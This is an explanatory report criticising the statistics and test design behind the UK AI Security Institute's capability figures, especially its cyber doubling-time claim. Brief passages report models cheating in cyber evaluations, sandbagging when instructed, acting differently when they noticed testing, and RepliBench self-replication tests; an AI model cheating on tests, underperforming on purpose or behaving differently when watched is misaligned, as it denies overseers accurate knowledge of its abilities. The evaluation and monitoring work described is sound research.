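# Methodological criticism of the UK AI Security Institute's capability claims

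## The institute's headline figures and how they are produced

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and publishes findings about what they can do. It focuses on abilities that matter for national security, such as carrying out cyber attacks, helping with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human control. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the present name in February 2025. He told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the focus on risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*).

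A few figures from those tests have become widely known. The best known is that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every few months. Ministers have cited it to business leaders and defence audiences, and the technology press has repeated it. Each such figure is a capability claim, meaning a statement about what a model can do, based on test results. Methodological criticism concerns whether the tests support these figures, not whether AI is dangerous.

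The AI Security Institute can test only what AI companies let it test. *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of the institute's posts, describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, as voluntary. Companies give the institute access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model, sometimes before public release and sometimes with different safeguards from those in the public version. The institute often cannot train the models further. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, says that in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models following work with developers and the US government. Later that month, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported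 an extra £120 million for the institute. The money will pay for more testing, but the institute will still need companies' consent to access their models.

For its first two years, the institute shared most results only with government and the companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends and drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. The report pools results and doesn't name models or companies. In 2026 the institute published posts on trends and on single named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, is the most important of these posts for the doubling claim.

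### The headline claims

| Claim | Published figure | What the institute measured |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks | Doubling roughly every 8 months (November 2025 estimate), then every 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | Tasks in its own cyber suite, by the time a human expert would need |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | From under 9% (late 2023) or just over 10% (early 2024) to 50% (2025) | Average success rate of the best model so far |
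| Biology answers | Up to 60% above PhD-level experts | More than 280 open-ended questions, on which experts scored 38% |
| Self-replication | From 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 | 11 of the 20 tests in its RepliBench benchmark |
| Simulated network attack | First completion of a 32-step attack (2026) | "The Last Ones", one of two simulated corporate networks |

The two starting figures for apprentice-level tasks are from different dates, so they do not contradict each other. However, the Trends Report defines "apprentice" in two ways. Its summary equates the term with less than one year of experience, while its glossary gives one to three years of professional work.

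The institute reports its biology scores relative to an expert baseline of 38%. A score 60% above that baseline is about 61% of the available marks, and the 2022 score, 40% below it, is about 23%. The institute published only the relative scores, so these absolute scores are calculated from its figures. At the higher score, the models far outperformed the experts, who earned only 38% of the marks, but still missed about 39%.

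RepliBench measures skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. The institute describes the tests as simplified versions of the real actions and does not treat success on them as proof that a model could do the same in the real world. Similarly, the 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", is a simplified version of a real attack. It takes place in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The network is small and undefended, and the model begins with a foothold inside. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack and GPT-5.5 the second. In tests the institute published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

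### From a task to a doubling time

The 4.7-month doubling time takes more steps to produce than any of the other headline figures, and the AI Security Institute has explained those steps in some detail. Each step involves a choice that is open to a different criticism.

The figures come from the narrow cyber suite, the institute's collection of self-contained cyber tasks. A task might ask a model to take apart a program to learn how it works, or to exploit a flaw in a website. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours. In the Trends Report the institute withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot inspect a suite that the institute both built and uses to report progress. The institute concedes that the suite covers only some of the abilities a real attacker would need.

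The institute then assigns each task a length using a human baseline, meaning the score or completion time of people on the same tasks. Experts were timed on a little over a third of the suite. For the rest, experts estimated how long the work would take, and the institute accepts that these estimates could be too high or too low. Its caption to the eight-month chart in December 2025 mentions only expert estimates. Any error in these times directly affects the doubling time, which is calculated from task lengths. Critics of human baselines also ask who the experts were and how many attempted each task.

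Next, the testers give the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps, and a token budget, which is the most text, counted in tokens (word fragments), that it may process in one attempt. Elicitation is the general term for using prompts, tools, computing power or further training to bring out the best a model can do. For the doubling time, the institute chose a simple scaffold and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and acknowledged that this understates what the models can do. It capped the budget because the newest models otherwise succeed so often that no time horizon can be calculated.

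By comparison, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, forty times as many. Limited elicitation lowers measured ability, but its effect on the measured speed of improvement is harder to determine. Recent models gain more from a large budget than older ones did, so a fixed cap may hide part of the recent acceleration. A July 2026 post, which the institute summarises in its index, reports that raising the cap changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

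The model then attempts each task repeatedly. Each attempt is called a run, and the standard in the Trends Report was ten runs per task. Repetition reduces the effect of luck on the results, but it adds no new tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more. Another hundred runs at each would measure performance on those six more precisely, but would not show how the model does on other tasks of that length. This is the small-sample objection, and it is strongest for the longest tasks, the range the newest models have reached.

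A capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security exercise solved by finding a hidden string of text, is easy to score because a program can check whether the model found the string. Biology answers have no such string, so the institute uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The institute says its work on checking these judges is unfinished. Even a correct string can be misleading if the model found it in a way the designers did not intend. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The underlying question is external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test.

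Averaging follows. In the Trends Report, a model that solves a task in 3 of 10 runs scores 0.3 on it, and the mean of all such task scores is the model's result. The institute attaches a standard error, an estimate of how far that average would vary if the sample were drawn again:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores and *n* is the number of tasks. Because *n* counts tasks and ignores runs, the formula respects the point about the seventh task. Readers who want more will look for a confidence interval, a range built so that, over many repetitions of the study, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The AI Security Institute printed one for a study of uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have an AI model, compared with a control group without one. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds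 of writing a workable laboratory protocol that a group with only the internet had, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. For the eight-month doubling time its text gives no interval, only the remark that the figure is an estimated upper bound, which means that the true doubling time could be shorter.

To calculate the doubling time, the institute uses each model's success rates across tasks of all lengths to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability. The method comes from METR, an American non-profit that uses it to measure AI systems on software work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. The institute limits this figure to the testing setup and token budget it used, and to tasks similar to those in the suite.

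The trend includes only the most capable model at each date. The charts in the Trends Report show these results as a stepped line that rises whenever a new model beats the old record. On any such chart the line can only rise, so a model that scores well by luck lifts it until another model beats that score. The institute points to an error in the other direction. It plots some older models at their original release date although it tested later and possibly better versions, which would make progress look slower than it was.

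In the last step, the institute fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons and uses it to calculate the doubling time, which is how long those horizons take to double. The 4.7-month figure is based on a small number of models released since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came later and lie well above the curve, and the institute says it cannot yet tell whether they mark a new trend. It calls the exponential an imperfect model and says it is not a prediction.

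### How ministers and the press worded the claims

The UK government's first announcement, a press release of 18 December 2025 titled *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stayed close to the institute's report. It says the duration of "some cyber tasks" is roughly doubling every eight months, and adds that the findings are neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. The release makes one error, which understates a model's achievement. It says the model completed an expert-level task that requires "up to 10 years of experience", but the institute had written over 10 years.

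In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published with the release, the UK government gives no capability figures but promises an authoritative picture of what AI systems "can and cannot currently do". The promise to show what systems cannot do is hard to reconcile with the institute's warning, in its own appendix, that the tests may underestimate the ceiling of capabilities. A failed test under limited elicitation is weak evidence that a model cannot do something.

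Four months later, after the institute had tested Mythos Preview, the technology secretary Liz Kendall and the security minister Dan Jarvis made a broader claim in a letter to business leaders dated 15 April 2026. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) stated that according to the institute "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight before. The quotation omits the word "cyber", but the surrounding sentences concern cyber attacks, so a careful reader would infer it. The four-month figure is harder to explain. The account the institute published in May gave its own estimate as 4.7 months, and gave four months as the doubling time for METR's software tasks with Mythos Preview included. The ministers may have had an unpublished estimate that included the new model, but if so, the published evidence does not allow anyone to check it.

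Two weeks after the letter, Kendall (2026) omitted the qualification about cyber in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. She said that "AI model capabilities" were now doubling every four months, and extrapolated that by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what takes software engineers weeks. The speech departs from the source in three ways. It applies a result about self-contained cyber tasks to AI in general, and it turns a curve fitted to past models into a forecast. It also treats task length as speed, although a time horizon measures how long the work would take a person, not how long the model needs.

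Such a forecast depends a good deal on the doubling time chosen. Over the 20 months from the end of April 2026 to the end of 2027, task length would grow 32-fold with a doubling time of four months, about 19-fold with 4.7 months, and less than sixfold with eight months.

By June the claim had narrowed again. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, Kendall said that "some model capabilities" were doubling every four months, which is much easier to defend. She also said that AI models were "surpassing PhD level intelligence". Her predecessor, Peter Kyle, was more exact in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* in February 2025, where he spoke of PhD-level performance "on chemistry and biology question sets". Kendall named no source for her claim, and the institute's question sets could not support it because they test knowledge of only two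 sciences.

Some of this looseness came from the institute. In the summary of its Trends Report, it wrote that "performance in some areas" was doubling every eight months, but the measure that doubled was the length of cyber tasks. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states in a heading that models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology, but the text below describes chemistry as still "fast catching up". The technology secretary's claims roughly match what a reader would take from the summaries and headings alone.

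The press mostly repeated the wording it was given. Computer Weekly correctly reported the December figure as the duration of cyber tasks, but in April it repeated the ministers' broader phrase and attributed it to the institute. A notice from the trade body techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, credited the four-month figure to the institute's "latest report", though the ministers' letter names no report. A security adviser quoted by IT Security Guru (2026) restored the word "cyber" and called the figure the detail that should stop every leader in their tracks.

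Coverage of the May post was better, perhaps because journalists had the method in front of them. CyberScoop kept the 80% reliability, explained what a time horizon is and rounded the figure to five months. Other articles made small errors. IT Pro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that newer models doubled their task length in 4.7 months, as if the number described a single jump, before quoting the institute's actual sentence. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* treated a line as a projection, though the institute had declined to call it one.

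### Where the criticism comes from

Very little published criticism addresses the institute's figures specifically. Political objections concern its powers of access and enforcement, not its statistics. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an MP asking a minister whether reliance on voluntary commitments through the institute was insufficient. Outside researchers have produced comparable numbers without commenting on the institute's. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, which used METR's method and ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. An independent estimate like this can support the institute's figure or cast doubt on it, but Lyptus did not present its estimate as a critique.

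Most of the usable objections therefore come from elsewhere. The largest source is the institute's own list of caveats, which is good evidence about how the tests ran, because only the institute was present, but weaker evidence about how much the flaws matter, because the institute is judging its own work. A second source is criticism of AI evaluation in general. A fault that is common in the field may be absent here, so each point needs checking against what the institute did. Anyone can also do arithmetic on the published numbers, as with the biology scores above. A sceptical reader can repeat these calculations, but they can't be done where the institute has withheld the data.

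## Elicitation: how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's ability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little room to work. Evaluators call the second case under-elicitation. Testers can't tell the two apart from a score of zero, so they have to improve the setup and test again. If the score rises, they had under-elicited the model. If it stays at zero, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the ability, although an untried method might still have worked.

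The distinction matters most when someone wants to use a failed test as reassurance. In November 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which are meant to show that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument is only as strong as the elicitation behind it. The institute's headline figures face a different problem because they describe what models can do, and under-elicitation makes them too low. The usual reply to this objection is that the figures are lower bounds, so the model can do at least this much whatever the test's flaws. That reply is mostly sound for a single score, but without further evidence it does not apply to a rate of growth, which is what ministers quoted.

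That evidence comes almost entirely from the institute's own staff. Some of them have since argued against the kind of fixed budget that the institute's doubling time depends on.

### What the institute leaves out

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, lists five ways to explore what a model can do. Testers can reword prompts, build better scaffolds, fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow set of tasks), adjust settings such as temperature (which controls how varied the outputs are), and get round the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The institute wrote that it used all five and still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have come close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

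The AI Security Institute was more specific about the gaps in the appendix to its December 2025 Trends Report. It wrote that it often has no access to fine-tuning, does not maximise the computing power models get at test time, and does not always try custom scaffolds.

The effect of leaving out fine-tuning is the hardest to judge, but the institute's research on persuasion gives some idea of it. Using open models, which they could train themselves, the researchers found that training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness more than making it larger did. Small models with this training could rival larger and more expensive ones. This shows that further training can matter a great deal, but persuasion differs too much from hacking to estimate how much training would add to a cyber score.

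A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute confirmed that models can do this when instructed to. It then ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. The institute accepts that the monitor could miss some sandbagging. On present evidence, the limits that testers set are a much more likely cause of low scores than sandbagging.

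### Two weeks of scaffold work

The Trends Report also contains the institute's clearest evidence on scaffolds. Institute staff spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model. They changed the tool through which the model enters commands, added material on known attack patterns to its standing instructions, and redesigned the agent to cope better with long tasks. They then ran each task 15 times with the new scaffold and 10 times with their previous best one, at 2.5 million tokens per run. The success rate was nearly 10 percentage points higher with the new scaffold.

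To reach a 25% success rate, the best scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one used. At that level of performance, switching to the better scaffold had the same effect as increasing the token budget nearly eightfold.

The institute's account is unclear about which tasks the 10-point gain was measured on. In the main text, performance rises on the "development set", the usual name for the tasks on which testers try out their changes, but according to the chart's caption, the development set is separate from the tasks in the comparison. This affects how far to trust the gain, because a scaffold that testers have tuned on certain tasks will tend to do better on those tasks than on new ones. AISI had warned in 2024 that elicitation can overestimate ability in this way, and said that it keeps the two sets of tasks apart for that reason. The gain is sound if the caption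 is right, but part of it may come from tuning if the main text is right. Either way, the experiment covers only one model.

The institute also used SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software engineering tasks, to track how much scaffolds helped over time. It compared the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the strongest models in the best scaffold that outsiders had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when good scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a basic scaffold performed worse than the previous generation in a good one. In more recent tests, the gap has narrowed. The institute could not tell whether newer models need less scaffolding, whether scaffold builders had yet to catch up with them, or whether the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

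### Scores as a function of compute

The institute has studied computing power at test time in much more depth. In March 2026 it published results from a joint study with Irregular, a security company, in which it ran part of its private cyber suite at up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more than older ones, which tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes. The institute warned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to determine the true success rates. It also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather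 than the scaffold.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to seven benchmarks and twelve models. All five authors work at the institute. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one, the testers told the model whether its answer was correct, and in the other they only acknowledged receiving it. The model could then try again, up to 999 times. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to take in, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary.

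For cyber tasks, the researchers reused earlier results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, at up to 50 million tokens, and from five models on "The Last Ones", at up to 100 million. The 8% of tasks that needed the largest budgets would then be about six of the 71.

Extra tokens helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. Going beyond the budgets that published evaluations typically allow raised scores by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and by about the same on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, though the researchers used only twelve of those problems. The gains were 1.3 points or less on two software benchmarks and almost nothing on a medical one. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when the budget ran out. However, the researchers' threshold for improvement was low, at one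 percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, so a model could exceed it while improving slowly.

The starting budget explains much of this difference. Published evaluations on the two software benchmarks already allow models up to about 7 million and 16 million tokens, so there was little left to gain. The cyber trend series starts much lower, at 2.5 million. The institute still does better than most of the field at stating its limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of the 61 published sources they reviewed gave no token limit.

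In July 2026 the institute converted its cyber curves into time horizons. It scored each long run as if it had stopped at a smaller token budget, so a success after 10 million tokens counts at a budget of 50 million but not at 2.5 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the frontier as a whole, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

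A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. The institute estimates that "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

The 14-hour figure needs caution because it exceeds the length of the suite's longest task, which is 12 hours. In May the institute still considered horizons impossible to calculate without the cap. In July it calculated one at 50 million tokens using a penalised fit, a statistical method that prevents extreme estimates where the data do not determine the answer. The strength of the penalty can affect the result, but the institute did not report it in its post. Raw success rates rise with the budget, so the direction of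 the effect is well supported, but the exact multiple is much less certain.

### Why the trend series keeps a small budget

A larger budget may show more of what models can do, but the best-known figure uses a small one to keep success rates low enough for the institute to calculate a horizon. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute gave a second reason: a common budget and a simple scaffold make results comparable across models and over time.

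Cost hardly explains the token cap. In the March study, a run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. The institute lacks harder tasks, and the cap is a way of making the existing ones harder.

The cap no longer achieves this for the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth every time once the institute lifted the cap. The difficulty of these tasks now limits the measurement of both models more than the token budget does. These results are also hard to reconcile with the July estimate, which put the frontier horizon at about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. A fitted horizon can be shorter than the tasks a model solves if the model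 fails enough shorter ones, but neither post explains the difference.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that anyone tracking a trend compare models at matched token budgets, across a large range of budgets. They warn that fixed-budget comparisons may otherwise become "increasingly misleading as models improve". The institute's doubling time is based on matched budgets, but not on a large range of them. The institute has since begun to test frontier models at several budgets. It is also trying to define the smallest informative budget for a test by checking whether more tokens still allow a model to solve harder tasks.

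### Are the results lower bounds?

The reply that scores are a lower bound is reasonable for claims about a model's level of ability. A model that solved half the tasks in a poor scaffold would very likely solve at least half in a good one. The exceptions are scores that testers raised by tuning on the same tasks or that models raised by cheating.

Growth is different. Suppose the true horizon doubles every *T* months, and the test captures only a fraction *c* of it. The measured horizon *M* after *t* months is then:

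log₂ *M* = log₂ *H₀* + *t*/*T* + log₂ *c*

where *H₀* is the true horizon at the start. If *c* stays the same, it shifts the whole line down and leaves the slope alone, so the doubling time comes out right even if every horizon is far too short. If *c* falls over time, growth looks slower than it is. If *c* rises, growth looks faster. The table gives an invented example in which the true horizon goes from 30 minutes to 4 hours in 18 months.

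| What the test does | Measured at the start | Measured after 18 months | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures the full horizon | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 6 months |
| Halves every model's horizon | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 6 months |
| Halves only the newer model's horizon, through a tight token cap | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 9 months |
| Halves only the older model's horizon, through a weaker scaffold | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 4.5 months |

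For models released since mid-2025, the published evidence on token budgets favours the third row. AISI found that the fitted trend for those models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days for the larger budget and 67 to 91 days for the smaller. The 60% does not apply directly to the 4.7-month doubling time (about 143 days), which covers models since late 2024. Even at 2.5 million tokens, the more recent models doubled their horizon much faster than that, so the choice of models changes the result about as much as the choice of budget.

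Work outside the institute mostly agrees that models do better with larger token budgets. The Decoder reported that in the Lyptus Research study, one model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, an American institute that studies AI risk, does not cover the UK tests, but it finds that larger models gain more per token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models benefit more on easier ones. It also finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it covers, which suggests that a larger budget would eventually stop making a difference.

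Some other kinds of missing elicitation would have the opposite effect. McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed budget across ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. Newer models tended to gain less from this than older ones on all five non-cyber benchmarks. A test that scores single attempts may therefore make growth look faster than it would be for an attacker who can keep starting again. The comparison covers six models and no cyber tasks, so it can only raise a doubt. The narrowing gap on SWE-bench raises a similar one, because if newer models need less help from a scaffold, a basic scaffold holds older models back more.

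The most serious way to overstate growth would be to test newer models with better scaffolds than older ones had. This is a small risk for the 4.7-month figure, because the institute describes using a single simple setup, chosen for comparability. The December figures are harder to defend because they draw on two years of tests, the institute improved its scaffold at least once before publishing them, and the Trends Report does not state which scaffold produced which point on the charts. In 2024 the institute also planned to reserve bespoke elicitation for models whose automated results already suggested a jump in ability. If the trend includes results from that extra work, the stronger models would have had more help than the others.

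A rough calculation shows that an unrecorded change of scaffold could distort the trend. The improved scaffold had the same effect as using nearly eight times the tokens, and in the July study twenty times the tokens lengthened one model's horizon sixfold. At that rate, the scaffold alone would lengthen a horizon nearly three and a half times, which is about 14 months of progress at the eight-month doubling rate. The calculation combines different models and measures, and it does not show that such a change happened. The apprentice-level result would be less affected. It rose by at least 41 percentage points, from under 9% to 50%, and if better scaffolds had added 10 points to the newer models alone, the rise would still be at least 31 points.

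The institute described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. Under-elicitation can justify that description only if it held newer models back more than older ones. In its December report, the institute gave a different kind of reason, which was that it had tested later versions of some older models. Evidence on token budgets followed only in 2026. Some of the apparent acceleration from 8 months to 4.7 may also come from a difference in setup between the two estimates. The December scaffold experiment already used 2.5 million tokens per run, which suggests that the token cap had not changed, but the institute has not said whether the scaffold had.

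## Small samples and missing confidence intervals

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even with perfect elicitation, a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A different set of tasks would also give a different average score. The small-sample objection is that AISI publishes figures without showing how much chance could have affected them. This objection comes mostly from general criticism of AI evaluation. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a contribution to the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that testers often treat models as if they always gave the same answer, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Hardly anyone outside the institute has applied the objection to its figures, although in most cases the calculation requires only published numbers.

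### Runs, tasks and models

Critics who call a sample small may mean that there are too few runs per task, too few tasks in the suite, or too few models behind a trend. Increasing each of these numbers helps with a different problem.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide by a researcher at Anthropic, splits the error in an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (*V*tasks + *V*runs / *K*) / *n*

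Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of runs per task. *V*tasks is how much the model's true success rate varies between tasks, and *V*runs is how much its results vary between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the variance that comes from *V*runs. In Miller's example, the model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Ten runs per task then cut the variance to 40% of its single-run value, and infinitely many would cut it to 33%, so the institute's standard ten runs would achieve nine-tenths of the possible reduction. For newer models, the institute has cut this to five runs on cyber tasks, which in the same example makes the standard error only about 8% larger than with ten.

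Repetition probably helps even less on tasks that require a model to act over many steps. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five institute researchers, tested four models on GAIA, a public benchmark of 165 such tasks, with ten runs per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time.

Adding tasks reduces both parts of the error, because *n* divides the whole expression. The institute's posts on the doubling time give no total for the narrow cyber suite, but the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports 95 tasks across four difficulty levels in *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. The institute's paper on cyber ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released over eighteen months on two ranges. Repeated attempts at "The Last Ones" still test the models on only one network.

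The institute acknowledges that it fitted its doubling time to only a few models. Adding models would make the slope of the trend more certain, but more runs, tasks or models would not correct a fault that all the tests share, such as a token cap that is too low.

### What a standard error covers

The Trends Report's standard error formula, *s*/√*n*, treats each task as an independent observation, as the AI Security Institute states in the report's appendix.

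Suppose a suite has 20 tasks, and a model always solves ten of them and never solves the other ten. Its average score is 50%. The standard deviation across tasks is about 0.5, so the standard error is 0.5/√20, or about 11 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 28% to 72%. Running each task a thousand times instead of ten would not narrow the interval. The testers would need 80 tasks to halve its width.

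A bar showing one standard error either side of the same result would run from 39% to 61%. It would contain the true value only about 68% of the time, and anyone who took it for a 95% interval would think the score twice as precise as it is. This is an easy mistake to make with the Trends Report because its charts follow different conventions. According to the captions, the bands on the scaffold experiment show one standard error, while the bars on a chart about persuasion show 95% intervals.

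The assumption of independence is harder to check. If several tasks rest on the same trick, a model that can solve one will tend to solve the rest, so the suite provides less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would. Miller recalculated the standard errors for three public benchmarks with related questions. The correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence on one benchmark, but only 10% larger on another. The institute has not said how closely its cyber tasks resemble each other. Its 11 self-replication tasks fall into four groups, such as obtaining computing power, so some dependence among them is likely.

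Standard confidence intervals are unreliable for small suites even when the tasks are independent. In *Position*, a paper from the universities of Bristol and Oxford, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results, each with 3 to 100 questions and a known true success rate. At 100 questions, intervals based on 1.96 standard errors contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and they performed worse on smaller sets. The method fails altogether when a model solves every task, as Mythos Preview did on the six longest cyber tasks, because the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that keeps a sensible width even when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For six successes on six tasks, it runs from 61% to 100%.

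If the 95 tasks are split evenly between the four levels, about 24 are at apprentice level. The standard error would then be at most 10 points for the 2025 score of 50% and about 6 points for the 2023 score of 9%. The headline rise of 41 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 64 points. On these numbers, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but chance in the choice of tasks can't account for all of it.

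The true interval is probably narrower. If the institute gave both models the same tasks, a suite that happened to be easy would have raised both scores, and part of the error would cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing models task by task and putting the interval on the difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for AI evaluations, recommends the same. Comparing models this way favours the institute, since its main claims are about change. Its charts put a separate bar on each model, which doesn't show how much of the error cancels.

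### Three successes in ten attempts

Chance matters more in the cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten attempts, and about 31% to 83% for six.

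These intervals overlap widely, but a direct test of the difference is more informative. For 6 successes in 10 against 3 in 10, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.37, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both models had the same true success rate. Mythos Preview would have needed nine successes to bring the *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The May results therefore don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at this attack.

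The same calculation applies to the two versions of Mythos Preview, whose scores were also 3 and 6. The AI Security Institute concluded from its newer results that later versions of the same model can bring notable jumps in capability. It also had evidence from the second range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the older version never completed. If the older version also had ten attempts, the *p*-value for that difference is about 0.21. Both differences favour the newer version, but either could be due to chance.

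One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, whatever the confidence interval. Failures are less conclusive, because a model with no completions in ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 28%, or 43% if it had only five attempts. Four of the older models had only five attempts at the full budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, never did, but comparing them on completions alone gives a *p*-value of 0.21.

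The average number of steps completed is more informative, because an attempt that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 3. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The sample is still ten attempts, not 320 independent observations, because later steps depend on earlier ones. McFadyen and colleagues grouped the 32 steps into nine milestones when they reused the data.

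The institute didn't publish how much the number of steps varied between attempts, but the published averages imply a minimum. Three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed ones averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6. About four-fifths of Mythos Preview's lead comes from its three completions. The standard error of Mythos Preview's average must be at least 2.2 steps. If the attempts by Opus 4.6 varied as much, the 95% interval for the six-step lead would run from about zero to 12. That is stronger evidence of a difference than the number of completions provides, but still borderline.

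The shaded band around each line in the institute's chart of these results shows the lowest and highest number of steps in any attempt. A reader could easily mistake it for a confidence interval, but a confidence interval shrinks as attempts are added, while the gap between the worst and best attempt can only stay the same or grow. Three of the older models had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that point. If results followed a bell curve, their bands would narrow by about a third there because fewer attempts remained. The institute marks the point with a dashed line and lists the number of attempts in the caption.

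One outside critic has specifically addressed the reliability of this result. In a personal blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) argued that at current prices and reliability a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and dependably. The small sample also weakens this criticism. If the true success rate is between 11% and 60%, a completed attack takes about two to nine attempts on average. A cost per success based on three successes in ten attempts could therefore be anywhere from just over a third of the true cost to double it.

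### Which figures carry an interval

The institute's treatment of uncertainty varies a good deal from one figure to the next.

| Figure | Sample size the institute states | Uncertainty it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every eight months | No number of tasks | None, but described as an upper bound |
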